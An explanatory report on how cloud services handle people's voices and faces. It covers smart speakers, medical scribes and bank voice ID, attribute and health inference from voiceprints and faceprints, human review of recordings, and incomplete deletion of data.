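# Privacy and trust costs of cloud services that process users' voices and faces

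## What happens to a voice or face that is sent to the cloud?

Many everyday services send a person's voice or face to a company's computers. A smart speaker uploads a spoken request and plays back an answer. In some hospitals, software records the conversation between nurse and patient and drafts the notes. Some banks check telephone customers by the sound of their voices, and some household devices with cameras recognise their owners by face. In each case, a machine-learning model on a remote server, rather than on the person's own device, turns the recording into text, a summary or a yes-or-no answer. This is usually called cloud processing.

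People benefit from sending their voices and faces to the cloud. A cook with wet hands can set a timer, a nurse can look at the patient instead of the keyboard, and a bank customer has one less PIN to remember. People also bear two kinds of cost. The privacy cost is the exposure, or risk of exposure, that a person bears by using the service or being near it, like a visitor whose voice is in the background of someone else's request. The trust cost is what people lose when they doubt the service and so avoid it, hold back around it, or spend effort on precautions.

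Privacy and trust costs can occur separately. Someone who never wonders where the recordings go may lose a lot of privacy without losing any trust in the service. A patient who doesn't mention her drinking because she wrongly believes that her insurer is listening is harmed by distrust, even though the insurer hears nothing. In WashU's *How Alexa is listening*, Umar Iqbal, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, blames a lack of transparency for much of the distrust of smart speakers. So it helps to know where a recording goes.

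### Why companies use remote servers

Voices and faces are sent to the cloud mostly because the AI models that process them are big. Speakers and phones do not have the processing power to run large models, as Iqbal explains in the same WashU piece. Smaller models do run on these devices, and Reid (2025) reports in *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker* that they have improved substantially but are still less accurate than those in the cloud. Keeping data on users' devices gives attackers no central target, as Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out. Apple still sends requests to servers when they are too complex for the models on its devices, and its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extending this practice to computers in Google's cloud.

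Cloud processing also lowers costs. A company can share expensive processors in a data centre among millions of customers, since most of them are not speaking at any given moment, so the device in the home can be cheap. When the company improves the model on its server, every customer gets the update at once, including those with old devices. The company can also use the recordings to train its models. Amazon does this, and argues that it needs a wide range of real speakers to cope with different accents, dialects and noisy rooms. This helps people whom speech recognition serves badly, but it also gives the company its own reason to want the audio.

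### A command to a smart speaker

When someone asks an Amazon Echo for tomorrow's weather, the microphone is already on. Until then, the device has only compared the sound in the room with the acoustic pattern of its wake word, such as "Alexa". According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, it stores and sends nothing until it finds a match. Google says its Assistant works in much the same way, checking snippets a few seconds long on the device.

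When the device detects its wake word, a light comes on and it starts streaming audio to the company. The stream includes audio from just before the wake word, a fraction of a second at Amazon and possibly a few seconds at Google. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* explains that a more powerful system on Amazon's servers then checks for the wake word again, and Amazon ends the stream if the system doesn't find it. This second check catches some false activations, in which the device mistook another sound for its wake word, but by then some audio has already left the house. The owner may later find that audio in the account's history.

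Amazon now holds a recording, and its software transcribes it and works out what the user wants. If the request involves a "skill", which is an outside developer's app for the speaker, the developer may receive the text but not the voice. Amazon then sends the answer back to the speaker. What Amazon keeps depends partly on the owner's settings. The owner can delete the recording and the transcript, have Amazon delete them after 3 or 18 months, or choose not to save recordings at all. With that last choice, Amazon deletes the audio once it has processed the request but keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last exchange in the conversation. Other records, such as an order or a shopping list, can last longer than both. Google does not save the audio unless the user agrees, but human reviewers, some of them from outside companies, read the text of queries after Google has detached them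 from the user's account.

Echo owners can no longer change a setting to stop their voice recordings from being uploaded, because Amazon withdrew its option for fully local processing in March 2025. Some Echo models can still follow a spoken request to switch on a lamp when the internet is down, but they send the recording to the cloud once the connection returns.

### A consultation recorded by an ambient scribe

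An ambient scribe is software that records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot is a widely documented example. The patient deals with the hospital, and Microsoft is the vendor, the outside company that processes the data on the hospital's behalf.

The nurse has to ask for the patient's consent, because the software does not. She then selects the patient on her phone and starts recording. If the wi-fi drops out, the phone keeps the recording and uploads it later. On Microsoft's servers, speech recognition turns the audio into text, and a further step tags who said what. According to Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper*, the system distinguishes only between the clinician and everyone else, so the patient and a daughter who came to help get the same tag. A large language model then writes a draft. The nurse needs to check it, since Microsoft warns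 that drafts can omit findings or include invented ones. Only what she files enters the patient's chart.

The hospital keeps the filed entry. The nurse can read the transcript during her shift but cannot play the audio, and the patient can access neither through the product. Microsoft keeps the most data, and its *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot* gives a limit of 90 days for audio, transcripts and the values drafted for the chart, and 180 days for dictation that helps the software adapt to a particular user's voice.

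Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* says there is no playback button because audio files "aren't retained after processing", but a few lines later it gives the 90-day figure for audio. The first statement may mean only that nurses have no copy. Even so, a nurse who had read only that answer could tell a patient, in good faith, that the recording was already gone.

### A call to a bank

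A bank that checks callers by voice needs the sound itself, whereas the speaker and the scribe mainly need the words. Voice ID, a call-centre product from Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a useful example because AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* describes every step. AWS ended support for the product on 20 May 2026.

On the first call, an agent confirms the customer's identity the old way, with a mother's maiden name or a one-time code. Meanwhile, the software collects 30 seconds of speech, not counting silence, from their ordinary conversation, so the customer doesn't have to recite a phrase. It then computes a voiceprint, a set of measurements used to recognise that person. On the next call, the software computes a new voiceprint from ten seconds of speech, compares it with the stored one for the person the caller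 claims to be, and produces a score from 0 to 100. The agent sees either "authenticated" or "not authenticated", based on a default threshold of 90. AWS let managers use the threshold to set their own rules.

The agent needs only that verdict, but the system that produces it stores the audio, the voiceprint and an identifier for the customer. The system's owner is not always obvious. In *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services*, Bibas (2024) describes calls to the financial firm John Hancock. The phone carrier passed the sound to Amazon's servers in Virginia, another vendor called Pindrop analysed it, and John Hancock's staff received only a risk score between 1 and 100. Banks' notices tend to describe the recipients in general terms. The Canadian bank Tangerine's *Statement Regarding Biometrics and Your Privacy* lists employees, affiliates and service providers among those who may have access to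 a voiceprint. Bank of Scotland's *Voice ID* says that the bank may share a customer's voiceprint with other companies in the Lloyds group whose products the customer holds.

### Recognising a person from a list of numbers

A modern voiceprint is usually based on an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a recording. Training adjusts the network so that recordings of the same person give similar lists and recordings of different people give dissimilar ones. A common network design is *ECAPA-TDNN* (2020), which Kang, Cho and Kim use in *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) to turn each recording, long or short, into 192 numbers.

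To compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, systems often compute their cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a closer match. Suppose, in a simplified example with three numbers per voice, the bank has stored (2, 1, 2) for a customer, and a new call from that customer gives (2, 2, 1). Multiplying the lists position by position and adding the results gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each list has length 3 (the square root of 9), so dividing by the product of the lengths gives a similarity of 8/9, or about 0.89. A stranger's call that gives (1, −2, 2) scores 4/9, or about 0.44. If the bank accepts anything above 0.70, it accepts the customer's call and rejects the stranger's.

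That cut-off is the acceptance threshold, and wherever the bank puts it, some calls will land on the wrong side. Letting an impostor in is a false acceptance. Turning the real customer away is a false rejection. Here is what a bank might see if it tried three thresholds on 1,000 genuine calls and 1,000 calls from impostors (the figures are invented):

| Threshold | Genuine callers rejected | Impostors accepted |
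|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5 (0.5%) | 80 (8%) |
| 0.70 | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| 0.80 | 90 (9%) | 3 (0.3%) |

At 0.70 both rates are 2%, which is the system's equal error rate. *Residual Information in Deep Speaker Embedding Architectures* (2023) describes this measure as the common way to evaluate speaker embeddings. It is useful for comparing systems but is a poor guide to how a system will perform at a given bank, because the bank can choose another threshold. A bank would probably rather use 0.80 and annoy 90 customers with security questions than let in 17 more thieves.

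On full-length recordings from VoxCeleb1, a standard collection of celebrities' speech, Kang and colleagues measured an equal error rate of just under 1% for a strong conventional system, little improvement on the 0.87% in the 2020 paper. The rate rose with shorter recordings, to 2.4% at three seconds, 5.2% at two seconds and 18.4% at one second. Their new method cut the one-second rate to 8.3% but did somewhat worse at three seconds, and it has yet to be tested with background noise.

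These numbers probably explain why AWS asked for ten seconds of speech. Identifying users is probably harder for a smart speaker, since a spoken command typically lasts under two seconds. But a smart speaker that confuses two sisters may read out the wrong calendar, which is less serious than opening the wrong bank account.

Faces are processed in the same way. *CN-Celeb-AV* (2023) took one frame in every 25 from a video, located the face, computed an embedding and scored it by cosine similarity. Amazon's "visual ID", which lets an Echo with a camera recognise members of the household, also uses what Amazon calls a "numeric representation" of the face. A faceprint is the set of numbers used to recognise a particular face, and "template" can mean either a voiceprint or a faceprint.

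All the examples so far involve verification, in which a person claims to be somebody and the system makes one comparison to check. Identification means finding out who an unknown person is by comparing one template with many, which gives more chances for a false match. *A Tale of Two Errors*, from the US standards institute NIST, suggests that a phone might reasonably accept the wrong person once in 10,000 attempts. At that rate, a search through a million templates would turn up about 100 wrong people, though real search systems are more complicated than a million separate checks, as NIST notes, and use other thresholds.

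A company can use the same voiceprint for both verification and search. AWS's product also compared callers with a watchlist of known fraudsters, so an honest customer could go through a verification and a small search in a single call. Only a company's own rules and the law limit how it uses a voiceprint.

Templates are also tiny. Ten seconds of uncompressed speech at a common quality, 16,000 two-byte measurements a second, takes 320,000 bytes. An embedding of 192 four-byte numbers takes 768 bytes, roughly 400 times less. A bank with a million customers could fit all their voiceprints into 768 megabytes, a small fraction of an ordinary phone's storage.

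Deleting a recording therefore need not delete the means of recognising the speaker. Each company decides whether it does. If an Alexa owner chooses not to save recordings, Amazon also deletes the voice IDs on the account. Bank of Scotland promises to delete the Voice ID of a customer who opts out. Tangerine deactivates the voiceprint but retains it "as required or permitted by law". Tangerine also assures customers that nobody can recreate a voice from the voiceprint, but this does not rule out recognition, since a template can identify its owner without reproducing a word. An embedding can be compared only with others from the same model or a compatible one, so a stolen voiceprint is of little use without such a model. This also gives companies a reason to keep the original audio, from which they can compute new templates when the model changes.

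### What encryption hides, and from whom

Companies usually answer questions about this by saying that they encrypt the data, which is true but incomplete. Encryption in transit scrambles a recording between the device and the server, so anyone who taps the wi-fi or the cable gets unreadable data. Encryption at rest scrambles stored files, which protects them if someone steals a disk. Microsoft uses both for Dragon Copilot and lets customers supply their own key for the stored data.

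Encrypting a recording on its way to the server does not hide it from the company that processes it. An ordinary speech model cannot transcribe encrypted audio, so the server has to decrypt it first. Apple says end-to-end encryption, in which only the people communicating hold the keys, does not work for large models in the cloud because the hardware "requires unencrypted access to the user's request". Microsoft tells nurses that selected employees may open recordings or transcripts of consultations in limited cases, to resolve a support ticket or to check clinical accuracy while improving the models. The patient therefore has to rely on Microsoft's access controls, and on Microsoft following them.

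## What can a company learn from a voice or a face beyond the request itself?

Suppose a woman asks her smart speaker when the pharmacy closes. The company needs only the content of the recording, her words, to answer her. But the sound can also identify her if the company has a voiceprint to compare it with. It also carries clues to things she didn't mention, such as her age, her accent, her mood or an illness that affects her speech. Researchers use the term "attribute inference" for working out such facts.

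A company can keep some of this information without the rest. A transcript preserves the words but loses most of the clues in the sound. The words alone can still reveal an illness, as in "remind me to take my lithium," and a history of such requests can contribute to an advertising profile. A voiceprint contains none of the speaker's words but reflects many of their attributes.

### Reading attributes from an embedding

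A voiceprint contains information about a person's gender, age and accent, even though it isn't designed to record them. The network that produces it learns to tell people apart using whatever differs between them, and these are among the most obvious differences. The information is spread across the numbers that make up the voiceprint.

To get them out, an engineer collects embeddings from people whose gender she already knows and trains a second, much smaller model on them, called a classifier. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the embedding *a* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

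$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\sum_i w_i a_i+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights until *p* is close to 1 for women and close to 0 for men. In the earlier example, the bank customer's stored embedding was (2, 1, 2) and the stranger's was (1, −2, 2). If the weights are (1, 1, −0.5) and *b* is zero, the totals are 2 and −2, so the classifier gives an 88% chance that the customer is a woman and a 12% chance that the stranger is. The classifier needs no audio, so a company that had deleted its recordings but kept the voiceprints could use this method years later to infer attributes that nobody had in mind when the customer enrolled.

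Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, trained slightly more complex classifiers on 192-number embeddings of about 1.1 million clips from 5,994 celebrities, then tested the classifiers on other celebrities. The last column shows the expected score from guessing each answer at random in proportion to how common it is.

| Attribute | Correct from one clip | Correct from all of a person's clips | Random guessing |
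|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 99% | 99% | 55% |
| Age (3 groups) | 76% | 83% | 71% |
| Accent (29 groups) | 64% | 75% | 39% |
| Profession (6 groups) | 53% | 60% | 42% |

A classifier can identify a speaker's gender almost perfectly from one voice clip, but it can barely infer age. Accuracy improves with more clips, and a bank or smart-speaker company usually has more than one. The result for profession is surprising because a person's job has little effect on their vocal cords. The classifier may have relied on speaking style, or on differences between the places where actors and politicians give interviews.

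*Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) gives the same ranking in its summary of earlier work: gender is the easiest attribute to extract, then accent, then age, where estimates were off by 4.9 years on average. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) shows that even embeddings made for recognising general sounds can reveal the speaker. All four kinds it examines could be used to pick out one speaker from five with better-than-chance accuracy, and they also revealed gender.

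Faceprints have the same problem. In *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks*, Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025) correctly predicted gender from faceprints for 95% to 98% of photos, age group for 88% to 95% and ethnicity for 92% to 99%. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. One of the two photo collections had only 80 people, four-fifths of its photos showed white people, and the classifiers may have recognised people from their training data. But the classifiers still predicted gender far better than chance when the researchers scrambled the faceprints to prevent anyone from reconstructing the face. So a promise that nobody can recreate a customer's voice or face from a template, like the one Tangerine makes about voices, gives little assurance that the template hides attributes such as gender.

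Inferring some attributes from a voice no longer takes the expertise to train a classifier, because anyone can ask a general-purpose AI model that accepts audio. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, asked 13 such models about eight attributes, using 22,064 clips, mostly from public lectures. The nine models they class as open-source averaged 93% on gender, but only 43% on health, 31% on age and 26% on income. Some of the weaker models gave much the same spread of answers for empty recordings, so they were guessing. The best model got income right 61% of the time. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better.

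OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio refused to answer every question about weight and 94% of those about income, while most of the open-source models answered nearly everything. When Wang and colleagues instructed six models not to infer personal attributes, refusals rose to almost 100% for income but stayed below 1% for gender. Such an instruction might stop a stranger from using a chatbot to pry, but it does much less to restrain the company that runs the model, since the company writes the instructions.

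All these experiments show what someone holding the data could do. They are not evidence that Amazon or any particular bank does it.

### From a few attributes to one person

Attributes that rarely identify anyone alone, such as "woman" or "over 50", can do so in combination. For example, a leaked recording might come from one of a hospital group's 3,600 employees. If half are women, 1,800 people remain. If a third of those are over 50, 600 remain. If one in 30 of those has a Polish accent, 20 remain, and if a fifth of those are nurses, the recording came from one of four people. A female nurse over 50 with the local accent is much harder to identify, because if 60% of staff share that accent, she is one of 72. These figures assume that the attributes are unrelated, so that Polish women over 50, for instance, are no more likely than others to be nurses.

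Privacy researchers call the size of this final group *k*. A person with *k* = 1 is unique. Rahman and colleagues counted *k* for 72 celebrities using gender, age group, accent and profession. They did this with the true attributes, and again with those that their classifiers inferred from an average of 342 clips per person:

| | True attributes | Inferred attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Unique people | 28 (39%) | 23 (32%) |
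| People in groups smaller than 5 | 47 (65%) | 49 (68%) |
| People in groups smaller than 10 | 52 (72%) | 58 (81%) |
| Median group size | 2 | 3 |

The classifiers' mistakes made fewer people unique, but they also broke up the larger groups in which people had been fairly safe. With only one clip per person, the average number of unique people was the same as with the true attributes. At the threshold of ten, the mistakes left 20% of people worse off and nobody better off.

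Rahman and colleagues repeated the single-clip test on speech from four systems that disguise the speaker's voice. Two made little difference. The other two reduced the number of people in groups smaller than five, but none of the four greatly reduced the number in groups smaller than ten.

A wrong description doesn't necessarily identify a speaker, even if it is unique, so the researchers also simulated an attack. The attacker has one clip from an unknown speaker and a labelled collection of recordings from all 72 speakers. He infers the four attributes from the clip, does the same for everyone in the collection, and looks for exact matches. If several people match, he picks one at random. He named the right person about a third of the time (a 67% error rate), compared with one time in 72 for a random guess.

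The error rate rose to 72% when the attacker used people's true attributes for the comparison instead of the classifiers' predictions, probably because the classifiers' mistakes are consistent. If a classifier puts a hoarse thirty-year-old in the oldest age group today, it will probably do so again next month, so the wrong age is as useful as the right one for finding her.

Disguising a clip raised the attack's error rate to between 71% and 82% when the attacker compared the clip with inferred attributes. Against true attributes the error rate was 58% to 76%, and three of the four disguising systems seemed to make the attack more successful than on ordinary speech. This is hard to believe, because a match with someone's true attributes requires all four guesses to be right. With one system, the classifiers got the profession right for only 26% of clips, so the attack should have succeeded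 at most 26% of the time, yet the reported rate implies 38%. Perhaps the rates leave out clips that matched nobody, a case Rahman and colleagues don't cover when they describe the attack. If so, the success rate of a third on ordinary speech is also too high. The counts of unique people don't have this problem.

The 72 celebrities, with 29 possible accents, are also a small and unusually varied group. The four attributes allow 1,044 combinations. If a bank's million customers were spread evenly over those, each combination would still contain nearly a thousand people, so an attacker would need more attributes or some other clue to identify someone. Anyone who has an undisguised recording and a set of voiceprints can do much better by comparing the voices directly. Attribute inference is a bigger worry when an attacker can't do that, for example because a company has disguised the voices or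 shared only a table of customer attributes.

### Signs of illness in a voice

Some illnesses change how people speak. Parkinson's disease stiffens the muscles and can make speech quieter and flatter. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) reviewed 68 studies, most of them on depression, and found that depressed people generally spoke more slowly and quietly, with longer pauses and less variation in pitch. A cheap test based on these signs could help people who never see a specialist.

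Published scores for detecting illness from a voice can look very high. *Unified Multi-task Learning for Voice-Based Detection of Diverse Clinical Conditions* (2025) describes one model that screens for nine conditions. Its AUC was 0.78 overall and 0.97 for Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment. (An AUC of 0.97 means that a random patient scores higher than a random person without the condition 97% of the time; random guessing gives 0.5.) *Voice-Based Detection of Parkinson's Disease Using Machine and Deep Learning Approaches* (2025) reviews 69 Parkinson's studies, in which the median best accuracy was above 90% for every type of model.

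There are good reasons to distrust such numbers. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, cut the speech out of recordings from five clinical collections and trained classifiers on what was left. On interviews with 275 people, some of them depressed, one version scored 0.74 out of 1 with either the full recordings or the silences alone. On recordings of people with and without dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speaking, it scored 0.87 with the full recordings and 0.90 with the silences. The classifiers probably relied on differences between microphones and rooms. In a collection of recordings of people who stutter, a classifier using only the silences scored 0.89 at identifying where a recording was made.

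Some of Jouaiti and Ma's results are less damning. In a set of smartphone recordings of people with and without Parkinson's, one version scored 0.87 on full recordings and 0.52 on silence, as expected if speech matters. But that result reversed after they filtered out background noise. The set contains 37 people, about seven of them in the test group, so one person could shift the score a lot.

Combining small collections of recordings can create another shortcut. *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (2026) points out that if depression is common in one collection and rare in another, a model can score well just by recognising which collection a recording came from. Researchers also make software mistakes. In August 2026, Iyer, Kemp and colleagues replaced the neural-network results of their 2023 Parkinson's study because they had implemented the analysis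 wrongly (*Author Correction*, 2026).

The obvious remedy is to test the classifier on new people recorded somewhere else, but Uy and colleagues found that only 2 of the 68 studies they reviewed did this. The studies had a median of 104 participants, and only three used speech captured in the background of daily life, which is what a smart speaker or an ambient scribe would record.

When researchers do run these tests, the scores tend to drop. In *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?*, Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues (2026) trained Parkinson's classifiers on one group of Spanish speakers and tested them on another. One group had 100 people and the other had 40. The two groups' recordings had different noise levels, and accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 percentage points. Classifiers trained on Parkinson's also gave similarly high scores to people with dementia, so they seem to detect something about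 ageing or ill brains in general.

Speech screening for Alzheimer's can also fail on data from a new source. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, examined 70 features of speech and language in four collections. For 59 of them, the difference between patients and healthy people reversed direction between collections. A standard method for handling such differences had an average AUC of 0.77 on collections it had not seen in training, but on the worst of them its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance.

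So nobody should believe a diagnosis that software has made from a voice command. But such diagnoses may still be possible, because a company with millions of recordings, and perhaps a record of the same customers' pharmacy purchases, has far more data than a hospital team with 104 volunteers.

Emotion is harder still to infer, because the training data lack reliable labels. A neurologist can confirm that someone has Parkinson's, but a recording is usually labelled angry because an actor was pretending to be angry or because listeners thought the speaker sounded angry. Neither kind of label establishes what the speaker felt. A classifier that agreed perfectly with those listeners would still be wrong about a customer who always talks loudly, or one who goes quiet when she is furious. Emotion classifiers also lose much of their accuracy on new collections of recordings, according to *A corpus-only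 AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*. EU law bans most uses of emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

### Health and character in a face

Software estimates age better from a face than from a voice. In 2014, the best program in a NIST test was off by 4.3 years on average. In the February 2026 round, the lowest error for South Asian women was 2.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

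The gap between how old people look and how old they are may reveal something about their health. Researchers at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham trained a tool called FaceAge to estimate age, using 58,851 photos of people presumed healthy. They then applied it to 6,196 cancer patients, who looked about five years older than they were, according to the group's *AI Tool Uses Face Photos to Estimate Biological Age*. Those who looked older tended to die sooner, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex and type of cancer. The group's *AI Tool that Estimates Biological Age from Face Photos* describes a later test on more than 24,500 patients over 60, in which those who looked at least ten years older than they were had significantly worse survival.

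These samples are much larger than those in the voice studies, and the result has held up in new patients. But nearly all of the evidence comes from people who already had cancer. *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy*, a study of lung cancer patients, notes that its patients were mostly white and all from one US state, and that sun exposure and cosmetic procedures could affect the estimates. FaceAge might help an oncologist choose a treatment, but it is much less clear what it can reveal about a healthy person who unlocks a bank account with a selfie.

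The evidence for claims about character is weaker. Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, used software to score the personalities of 96,909 business-school graduates from their photos. Men whose faces scored in the most "desirable" fifth had first jobs that paid 8.4% more than those of men in the bottom fifth, and for women the gap was 11.8%. The gap shrank to between 4% and 5% after the researchers accounted for attractiveness, race, business school and other factors. The salaries were estimated from details such as employer and job title.

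In an earlier test, the software's scores correlated at only 0.14 to 0.36 with people's own answers to a personality questionnaire, accounting for 2% to 13% of the variation. The link with pay may also exist because employers favour certain faces. If so, software that picks applicants by their photos would repeat the employers' prejudice in what is presented as a personality score. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) reports that researchers broadly regard inferring protected attributes, such as race or sexual orientation, from appearance as fundamentally problematic.

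### When the inference is wrong

A person can suffer from what a company believes about her, for example about her health, even if the belief is wrong and the company has not learned her secret.

When a condition is rare, false flags can easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a company screens 10,000 callers, of whom 100 have Parkinson's, with a classifier that correctly identifies 90% of people with the disease and 90% of those without it. It will flag 90 callers who have Parkinson's and 990 who don't, so eleven of every twelve flags will be wrong. An insurer might quote a higher price based on a flag alone, without the examination a doctor would use to follow it up.

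The mistakes would affect some people more than others. Someone with a stammer, a strong accent or a bad microphone sounds unlike most of the people in the training data, so the same mistake may recur on every call. *Using voice and speech data in healthcare*, a review of ethical issues, mentions false interpretations when an analyst lacks background information about the speaker. Without that information, a company may mistake a widower's grief for depression when he calls his bank the week after the funeral, or a nurse's tiredness at the end of a night shift for illness.

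A correlation that holds across a large group can still mislead about individual members. Guenzel and colleagues warn of statistical discrimination, or judging individuals by the average of people who resemble them. An employer who relied on their face-based personality scores would turn down many conscientious applicants.

These people would also find it hard to object. A customer who sees her name misspelt on a letter can ask the bank to correct it, but if software has marked her as a depression risk, she may notice only that the bank has turned down her loan.

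## What can happen to the data after the request has been answered?

If a company deleted a recording as soon as it had answered the request, nobody could later analyse, overhear or steal it. Most companies keep some data, often for good reasons. Engineers need examples of a system's mistakes to fix them. Google, for instance, uses Assistant data partly to reduce false activations, which would be hard without records of past ones. A bank with a watchlist of fraudsters has to keep their voiceprints. The law sometimes requires firms to keep recordings too. Investment firms in the EU, for example, must keep recordings of calls about clients' orders for at least five years.

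Even if a user accepts all of these reasons, any copy of her data can reach people she never considered, such as a contractor in another country or a detective.

### Human reviewers

Speech-recognition software often can't detect its own errors, so companies have people listen to a sample of recordings and transcribe them or judge the software's response. According to *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), Apple's reviewers checked whether Siri had recognized the request correctly, whether it had responded appropriately, and whether the user had meant to activate it, which requires listening to some recordings made by accident.

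Most users probably learned in 2019 that people may listen to recordings of their requests. *The 'Less Sexy Side' of A.I* (Newcomb, 2019) describes a Bloomberg report from that April about a worldwide team that listened to Alexa requests. The technology news site GeekWire reported that the team had thousands of members and that a contractor had leaked more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings to the Belgian broadcaster VRT. It also cited the Guardian's report that Apple's contractors regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex.

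Google said that its reviewers listened to about 0.2% of audio clips, and Apple said under 0.2%. At a rate of 0.2%, reviewers would still hear roughly seven requests a year from someone who makes ten a day, or 3,650 a year.

Google's *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data* says that the company detached clips from users' accounts before review and told reviewers not to transcribe background conversations. Detaching a clip from an account doesn't help a woman who says her name and address in it. The instruction about background conversations works only if reviewers follow it, and the leak came from a reviewer who had broken Google's rules.

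All three companies changed their practices within months. Apple, which went furthest, stopped keeping audio by default, asked users to opt in to review, and allowed only its own employees to listen, though it still used transcripts to improve Siri. Google announced in *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant* that people who had agreed to store their audio would have to confirm that choice before reviewers heard any more of it. It also promised to delete most stored audio after a few months.

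Amazon let users opt out of human review of their recordings but left it on by default. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Amazon considered opting everyone out automatically but decided against it because human review was "critically important to making Alexa better". Amazon is probably right about how much review helps Alexa, but many people never look at their settings, so its default kept many more recordings available to reviewers than Apple's did.

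In October 2026 a US judge gave final approval to a $68 million privacy settlement with Google (Rijo, 2026, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*). The plaintiffs alleged that Google's devices had recorded people who hadn't said the wake word, and that Google had sent recordings to outside contractors without permission. Google denies wrongdoing and settled before a trial could test the claims.

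About 1.49 million people applied for a share of the settlement. Those who bought a device can expect $18 to $56, and those whose conversations were recorded by mistake $2 to $10. The buyers were in a stronger legal position because the judge had earlier allowed only them to sue as a group. Apple agreed to a similar settlement of $95 million in December 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026).

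Reviewers now see video as well. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers published interviews with workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, who had labelled footage from Meta's camera-equipped glasses. The workers said they had seen bank details and people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Fortune (2026) reported that the wearers' footage was open to review because they had opted in to share data for AI training. A Meta spokesperson quoted in *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) described the condition for review more broadly: "If you use Meta AI, we may review that data". The spokesperson also said that Meta filters the data to help remove identifying information, but the US lawsuit against the company alleges that workers could still see recognisable faces.

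Even a wearer of Meta's glasses who knowingly opts in cannot consent for bystanders. In August 2026 the plaintiffs expanded their suit against Meta to cover them. Meta disputes the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. By August Meta had ended its contract with Sama, which gave 1,108 employees notice of redundancy, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*. Meta said Sama had not met its standards, but Sama said nobody had told it of any failing, and a Kenyan workers' advocate called the cancellation retaliation. Data-protection regulators in Britain and Kenya have made inquiries.

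### Copies that outlast the delete button

Deleting a recording is harder than it looks because a company rarely has just one copy. The audio and transcript of an Alexa request may each also be in backups or in separate databases that engineers use to improve the product, and a delete button removes only the copies it is connected to.

The best-documented case concerns Alexa and children. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that, until mid-2019, Amazon removed the audio when a parent deleted a child's recording but kept the transcript and continued using it to improve Alexa. Parents couldn't tell, because the text disappeared from the screen along with the "play" button. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, which included their names, birth dates and genders.

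According to the complaint, 30,000 Amazon employees could open users' recordings for about a year, though roughly half had no business reason to, and the company failed to delete some users' location data when they asked. Amazon found the deletion problem in February 2018, wrongly marked it as fixed that October, and was still finding related errors in early 2022. It seems more likely that Amazon lost track of its copies than that it planned to defy its users, but it kept their data either way.

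Amazon gave three reasons for keeping children's recordings indefinitely by default: to respond to commands, to let parents review what their children had said, and to improve speech recognition. The government replied that responding to a command takes a few seconds, and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping a recording forever. The third reason has some merit, because children's speech differs from adults' and a system trained only on adults would recognize it poorly, but it doesn't justify keeping a child's words after the parents have asked Amazon to delete them.

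Amazon settled the case for $25 million, or about 35 minutes of revenue based on the complaint's figure of more than $380 billion a year. The other terms may matter more. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency that brought the case to the Justice Department, said the order would stop Amazon from using voice data to create or improve products after a user had asked for the data to be deleted. Amazon must also delete child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*.

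Amazon denied breaking the law and settled the case, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. In its public reply, the company said parents could easily delete both recordings and transcripts, but it did not say whether they could do so before mid-2019.

### Reuse for training

Engineers train a speech recogniser by running it on recordings with correct transcripts and adjusting the numbers inside the model to reduce its errors. If a user later deletes her recording, those numbers do not change. The surest way to remove the recording's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is expensive. None of the terms that the FTC lists for the Alexa order requires Amazon to discard models it had already trained.

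Companies that run voice assistants have trained models on users' speech. Amazon acknowledges this, and Apple said in 2019 that it sometimes used both audio and transcripts to train Siri. One person's shopping requests probably have very little effect on a model trained on millions of voices, so the stronger objection to this training is about permission and who profits.

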